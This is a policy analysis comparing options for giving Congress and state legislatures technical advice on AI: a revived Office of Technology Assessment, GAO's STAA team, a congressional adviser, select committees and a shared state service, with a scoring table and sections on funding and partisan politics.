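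Quick answers would help members judge proposals from people with a stake in the outcome. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026), lobbyists for AI companies are circulating draft bills in Congress. One would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. If a member asked the office what this bill would leave out, staff who knew the subject could explain within two weeks that the government might be unable to act on harm that builds up slowly, or on a model that nobody has tested well enough to call the danger imminent. They could not determine in that time whether any existing model meets the standard, unless somebody had already run the tests.

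The bill's supporters include the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that keeps OTA's online archive. In *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act*, it responds to the objection that Congress already has agencies for this work. It argues that GAO mainly evaluates programs already running and that CRS has to cover every subject before Congress. Even technically minded members need help outside their own fields. In Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), Representative Sean Casten says he is confident judging energy technologies but claims no such expertise on cybersecurity.

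The Board would have to balance, as far as practicable, the number of assessments the office undertakes for lawmakers of each party, and publish the figures every year. This would help the minority, which at OTA needed a committee chair's cooperation to get a study. But counting studies is a crude way to measure fairness, because a six-month brief on chatbots would count the same as a two-year study of licensing. If one party asked for only three studies, the Board might have to turn down good requests from the other to keep the numbers close. It is also unclear how to count a joint request from a Republican and a Democrat, which the sponsors of the main AI bills would probably make.

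The office could appoint scientists and engineers from universities, companies and research institutes for up to a year, with safeguards against conflicts of interest. Like others on one-year secondments, they would be more useful for the 14-day answers than for long assessments.

Earlier versions of the bill failed. Rep. Mark Takano (2019) announced the first with Rep. Bill Foster and Senators Mazie Hirono, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican. Takano tried again in 2022 and 2023. The American Institute of Physics' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2022) lists 31 Democratic cosponsors and no Republicans for that year's House bill. For the 2023 House bill, the institute lists 11 Democrats and no Republicans, although Tillis backed the Senate version. The current bill's sponsors include a House Republican, Jay Obernolte, who also helped write the Great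 American AI Act.

The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023), set no deadline for answers but required the office to provide "objective policy options" to members who asked how to achieve their goals. The staff would not have had to choose a policy objective, because the member would supply one. But a member who wanted to abolish all AI regulation could have asked for the best ways to do it, and opponents who saw only the answer might have thought the office was acting as that member's consultant.

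FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* reports that H.R. 10946 specifies no funding and that the latest request was for $6 million. Graves and Schuman report that OTA at its peak had about 140 full-time employees and a budget of $22 million, which would be roughly $45 million today.

GAO's budget request for 2027 is about $268,000 per employee. At that rate, $6 million would pay for 22 people. If each of the 535 voting members of Congress asked one question a year, and each answer took one person two weeks, answering them would take all 22 people's time. The same work would take about a sixth of the staff's time in an office of OTA's old size. A poorly funded office with a 14-day deadline would therefore become a service for answering questions, which Congress already has in CRS.

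When the sponsors introduced the bill, Congress had only about two months left to pass it. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress opens in January 2027, they will have to reintroduce it. Its chances may then improve, because Democrats will control both chambers and have cast most of the votes for OTA in recent years. But if nearly all its support comes from one party again, a later Republican majority could easily close the office. A small agency with its own budget line is convenient to cut, as OTA was in 1995.

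### A larger team at GAO

GAO already has much of what a revived OTA would have to build, including analysts, outside reviewers and a routine for publishing assessments. In 2020 it planned to expand STAA from 70 to 140 staff, according to Graves and Schuman, and the team has since passed 100. But no statute requires GAO to keep STAA, so a future head of the agency could shrink it or merge it into another team.

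The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress created to study how biotechnology affects national security, wants to change this. Its fact sheet, *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), describes a draft bill that would make STAA a permanent part of GAO and authorize $13.4 million a year for it for ten years. At GAO's average cost per employee, that would pay for about 50 people, or no more than half of STAA, so the team would still depend on GAO's general budget. At the start of each Congress, STAA would tell members which technologies it could analyze for them. This might prompt members to ask about loss of control when they would not otherwise have thought to. As of July, NSCEB was still looking for members to introduce the bill.

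An auditor's habits are useful for studying AI companies. Auditors ask for records, check claims against them, write down how they reached their conclusions, and are used to people who would prefer not to answer. But an audit usually compares what an organization did with what it was supposed to do, and there is no such record for a law that Congress has not yet passed. If Congress asked about shutdown powers, an auditor could check whether the Department of Homeland Security has the staff to use them, but predicting how developers would respond to the threat of a shutdown takes a different kind of work.

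In 2018, Congress asked the National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA), a nonprofit, to study where Congress gets its scientific advice. *Study Complicates Campaign to Revive Congressional Technology Office* (Thomas, 2019) reports that some of the people NAPA consulted doubted that GAO's "audit culture" suited forward-looking analysis, or that GAO could hire well-qualified scientists. The NAPA panel believed GAO could do such work but expected it to need time to build a reputation. Seven years later, GAO has shown that it can write forward-looking reports on AI, though it has been timid about options that would bind companies.

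The greater danger to STAA may come from disputes that have nothing to do with technology. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee approved a 49 percent cut to GAO's budget, according to CSRL's *OTA*, a page from a group campaigning for OTA's return. FedScoop's *GAO’s IT division has been ‘hard hit’ by departures* puts the proposed cut at 40 percent. The proposal failed and GAO's funding stayed roughly flat, but almost 200 employees left after the dispute. GAO's 2027 request would support 3,210 full-time positions, about 10 percent fewer than at the end of fiscal 2024, and its acting head told Congress that the staff losses might make GAO slower to start new work.

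In May 2026, the House committee tried again to cut GAO's funding, by 25 percent. On November 12, Senate Republicans instead proposed raising it by almost 6 percent to $860 million (Heller, 2026, *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*). Congress has until December 11 to pass a spending bill or another stopgap. GAO has become controversial because it accuses the White House of breaking budget laws, and the White House replies that GAO has no authority over the administration.

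GAO has also lacked a permanent head since Gene Dodaro retired in 2025. Republicans want to confirm a successor before Democrats take over the Senate. The president nominates GAO's head, the Comptroller General, for a 15-year term, so the choice could have a lasting effect on the independence of Congress's AI advice. OTA's director, by contrast, was chosen by its Board.

### An adviser who knows whom to ask

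NAPA thought OTA had been a strong source of advice, but that a new OTA would be hard to establish and would face the same political dangers. It recommended strengthening GAO and CRS, and creating an Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor led by an eminent scientist or engineer. The advisor would help committees hire their own technical experts and pay outside organizations for horizon scanning.

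NAPA's interviews showed that congressional staff wanted answers within days or hours, personal advice from experts, introductions to leading specialists, and detailed reports. An adviser is best suited to making introductions. If an aide wanted to know whether a company's safety test was any good, the adviser could find the right analyst at STAA or a university researcher who had run similar tests. But NAPA called the gap in this kind of help "modest."

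NAPA's evidence came from 127 people, including 24 current congressional staff and one sitting member of Congress. Some staff told NAPA they were too busy to talk. The busiest offices, which probably need the most help, may therefore have had the least influence on the proposal.

Takano's deputy chief of staff, Yuri Beckelman, objected that NAPA had no business deciding what Congress could protect from political attack. "It is our job to figure out how to defend it," he said. He thought an office with a bipartisan board would be easier to defend than an adviser, because the board's members would have a reason to stand up for the office. This is a good point, although OTA's Board could not save it in 1995. The study also affected the debate before anyone acted on its advice. Senate appropriators gave OTA no money in their 2019 bill, saying they were waiting for NAPA's report.

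NSCEB revived the idea in July 2026 with its *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill that specifies no funding amount. The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate, by custom the majority party's longest-serving senator, would appoint the adviser for a renewable five-year term. They would choose from six people, three from CRS and three from STAA, recommended by two congressional committees. If the adviser came from CRS, the deputy would have to come from STAA, and vice versa. Executive agencies would have to give the adviser any requested information unless a law prohibited it.

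A CRS or STAA employee would know which colleague to call, but would probably not be the eminent scientist whom NAPA thought members would listen to. The draft also gives the minority little protection. If one party controlled both chambers, its leaders would choose the adviser from a list drawn up by committees it also controlled. Either chamber could remove the adviser by resolution at any time, including for telling members something unwelcome about AI.

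NSCEB's fact sheet describes the office mainly as a hub that would direct questions to the right place, but the draft bill does not list this among the office's functions. The bill's 90-day deadline for appointing the first adviser also mistakenly refers to the paragraph on removal. A sponsor could easily fix both.

The monthly briefings are more worrying. Technology industry leaders would contribute to the briefings, which would be off the record according to the fact sheet. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, object to the Senate's closed AI forums of 2023 for the same reason. The adviser's staff would at least hear the leaders' claims and could check them afterward, but the draft does not require the staff to do so.

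### Bodies that recommend

Some legislators may want experts or colleagues to recommend a policy, and California has tried this with an expert commission. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on the safety of the largest AI models and asked a group of experts for advice. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank.

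They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* about nine months later, in June 2025. It supported greater transparency from developers, protection for whistleblowers, outside evaluation and a system for reporting incidents, but did not endorse a particular bill. State Senator Scott Wiener then added transparency requirements to a bill already before the legislature, and Newsom signed it that September. The report led to a law faster and more clearly than OTA's work usually did. But Wiener had also written the vetoed bill and already wanted California to regulate AI, so the report's main effect was probably to shape a law that Newsom would accept.

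The governor, not the legislature, commissioned the experts and chose their leaders, and a governor with different views could have chosen different people. Li was also running an AI company at the time. An assessment body could have similar problems with its panelists, but its staff would write the options and would still be there a year later to update them, whereas a temporary commission has usually disbanded by the time its advice needs revising.

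Several Democrats in the US Senate want a select committee on AI, which would be a panel of members set up specifically for that subject. Senator Ruben Gallego asked for one on September 9, 2026, and Senator Ben Ray Luján followed on September 24. Luján wants it to hold hearings, develop policy recommendations and coordinate the work of existing committees, but he did not say who would sit on it or exactly what it would cover (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). So many committees deal with AI that a bill can easily get stuck between them. A select committee might fix that if the chairs of the other committees cooperated, but an assessment body could not.

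Senate Democrats may not create the select committee on AI that Senator John Hickenlooper proposed in November. Senators Ron Wyden and Bernie Sanders, who expect to chair committees in the new Congress, did not immediately endorse it. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, said that taking the issue away from existing committees "makes no sense," according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026) reported that Senator Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both chambers and made it part of his campaign for majority leader. But Senate Democrats reelected Chuck Schumer 38 to 12 on December 1, according to WPXI's *The Latest*. Schumer's spokeswoman had said he was preparing an AI agenda with the incoming committee chairs, which suggests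 that he would rather work through them.

The House could also create a select committee. According to National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections*, the new majority will likely settle such questions in the rules it adopts in January.

Recommendations from members of Congress do not always become law. In 2024 Schumer's bipartisan working group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI over three years, including on safeguards. Hickenlooper now says there is "a perception that we haven't done anything." A House select committee on modernizing Congress also recommended making STAA permanent, and NSCEB was still urging Congress to do so in 2026.

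A select committee could question the head of an AI company in public, and the chamber could let it demand documents. But its members would also need technical staff to explain the evidence and help them recognize evasive answers, and those staff would work for politicians who have to defend their recommendations at the next election. France's OPECST combines assessment with recommendations by legislators, but it is a permanent body that has had decades to develop its own working practices.

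### A service for the states

States may need help with AI even more than Congress does. Legislators in 48 states introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026, an average of 28 per state, according to Transformer. A Democratic-controlled Congress would be far less likely to override state AI laws, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules*, which would leave laws in states such as California, New York and Texas to set the standard for companies.

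Many of these bills raise the same technical questions. Legislators in Ohio and Oregon might both want to know how to define a frontier model, or whether an outside auditor could detect a hidden flaw. A shared service could answer these questions once for both states, and each state's staff could then write policy options that fit its constitution and budget. EPTA's members divided the work on their AI and democracy report in a similar way.

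A shared service would also be cheap. If 48 states split a $6 million cost equally, each would pay $125,000, less than half of what GAO spends per employee. The National Conference of State Legislatures, which already tracks AI bills for its members, might be a natural host because legislators of both parties use it.

Many state legislatures meet for only a few months a year, and the Texas legislature normally meets every other year. In a short session, even a 14-day answer could come after a committee vote. But the service could use the long breaks between sessions for fuller studies and spend the sessions answering questions.

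Its main weakness would be that it answers to several states at once. Democratic and Republican states might disagree about which subjects to study, and a state that disliked a report could stop paying. States also have little power to make a developer outside their borders open its records, although a state with a reporting law could share what it receives if that law allowed it. Small states would gain the most from a shared body, while California might see little reason to pay for one when it can hire its own experts.

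### How the designs compare

The scores below run from 1 (poor) to 5 (good). They apply if Congress passes H.R. 10946 and the adviser bill as written, with modest funding, and STAA continues at about its present size.

| Design | Speed | Trust across parties | Access to evidence | Depth | Resistance to closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revived office | 4: must answer in 14 days, but long studies need the Board's approval | 4: the parties share control equally, though some Republicans remember OTA as biased | 4: a right to agencies' information, and the Board can subpoena companies | 3: designed for full assessments, but quick answers could crowd them out | 2: small, with its own budget line, and Congress has closed it before |
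| STAA at GAO | 3: quick briefings, but full assessments can take two years | 3: senior members of both parties can make requests, but GAO is in a dispute with the White House | 3: strong on agencies' records, weak on private companies | 4: a large team with an established method | 4: GAO is large and members use it constantly, so deep cuts have failed so far |
| Adviser | 4: can pass a question to an existing expert at once | 2: majority leaders choose the adviser, and either chamber can remove one | 3: agencies must share information, but companies need not | 1: few staff, who depend on other people's studies | 2: a small new office with no board to defend it |
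| Select committee | 3: can hold a hearing within weeks, but agreeing on advice takes longer | 2: members take sides, and the majority leads | 4: can question executives in public, and demand documents if the chamber allows it | 2: members have many other duties | 1: may end with the Congress that created it |
| Shared state service | 3: one answer can serve many states, but each must adapt it | 3: neither party controls every state, but states may disagree about subjects | 2: whatever reports state laws provide | 3: states can pool money for experts | 3: can survive the loss of a few states, but not of the biggest contributors |

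An expert commission like California's would have less access to evidence than a select committee, because it normally cannot demand documents, but it would study the subject in more depth. It might also earn more trust, depending on who chose its members.

A total for each row would mean little, because it would weight every column equally. A member who fears an AI disaster within a year would care most about speed and access to evidence, and might accept an office that did not last. Someone who wants Congress to have good advice in 2050 should care more about resistance to closure.

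Some of the scores are also debatable. OTA operated for more than two decades, longer than most select committees last, while STAA has existed for only seven years. If the House's proposed cuts to GAO had passed, STAA's score for resistance would look too high. The revived office's score for depth depends almost entirely on funding, and it would deserve a 5 with OTA's old budget in today's dollars.

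Congress could also combine the designs. The adviser bill already relies on STAA and CRS for candidates and most answers, and a select committee could commission assessments instead of relying on witnesses. Graves and Schuman would keep STAA for most of OTA's former work, especially on federal programs and spending, and add a smaller office for horizon scanning and emerging technologies. That office would avoid GAO's bureaucracy and could start work sooner.

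That division makes sense for fighter jets or medical research, which the government pays for. But private companies build frontier AI mostly with their own money, so much of the work on its risks would fall to the smaller office, even though AI is one of the hardest technical subjects Congress faces. Congress could avoid this by letting STAA's larger team share the work.
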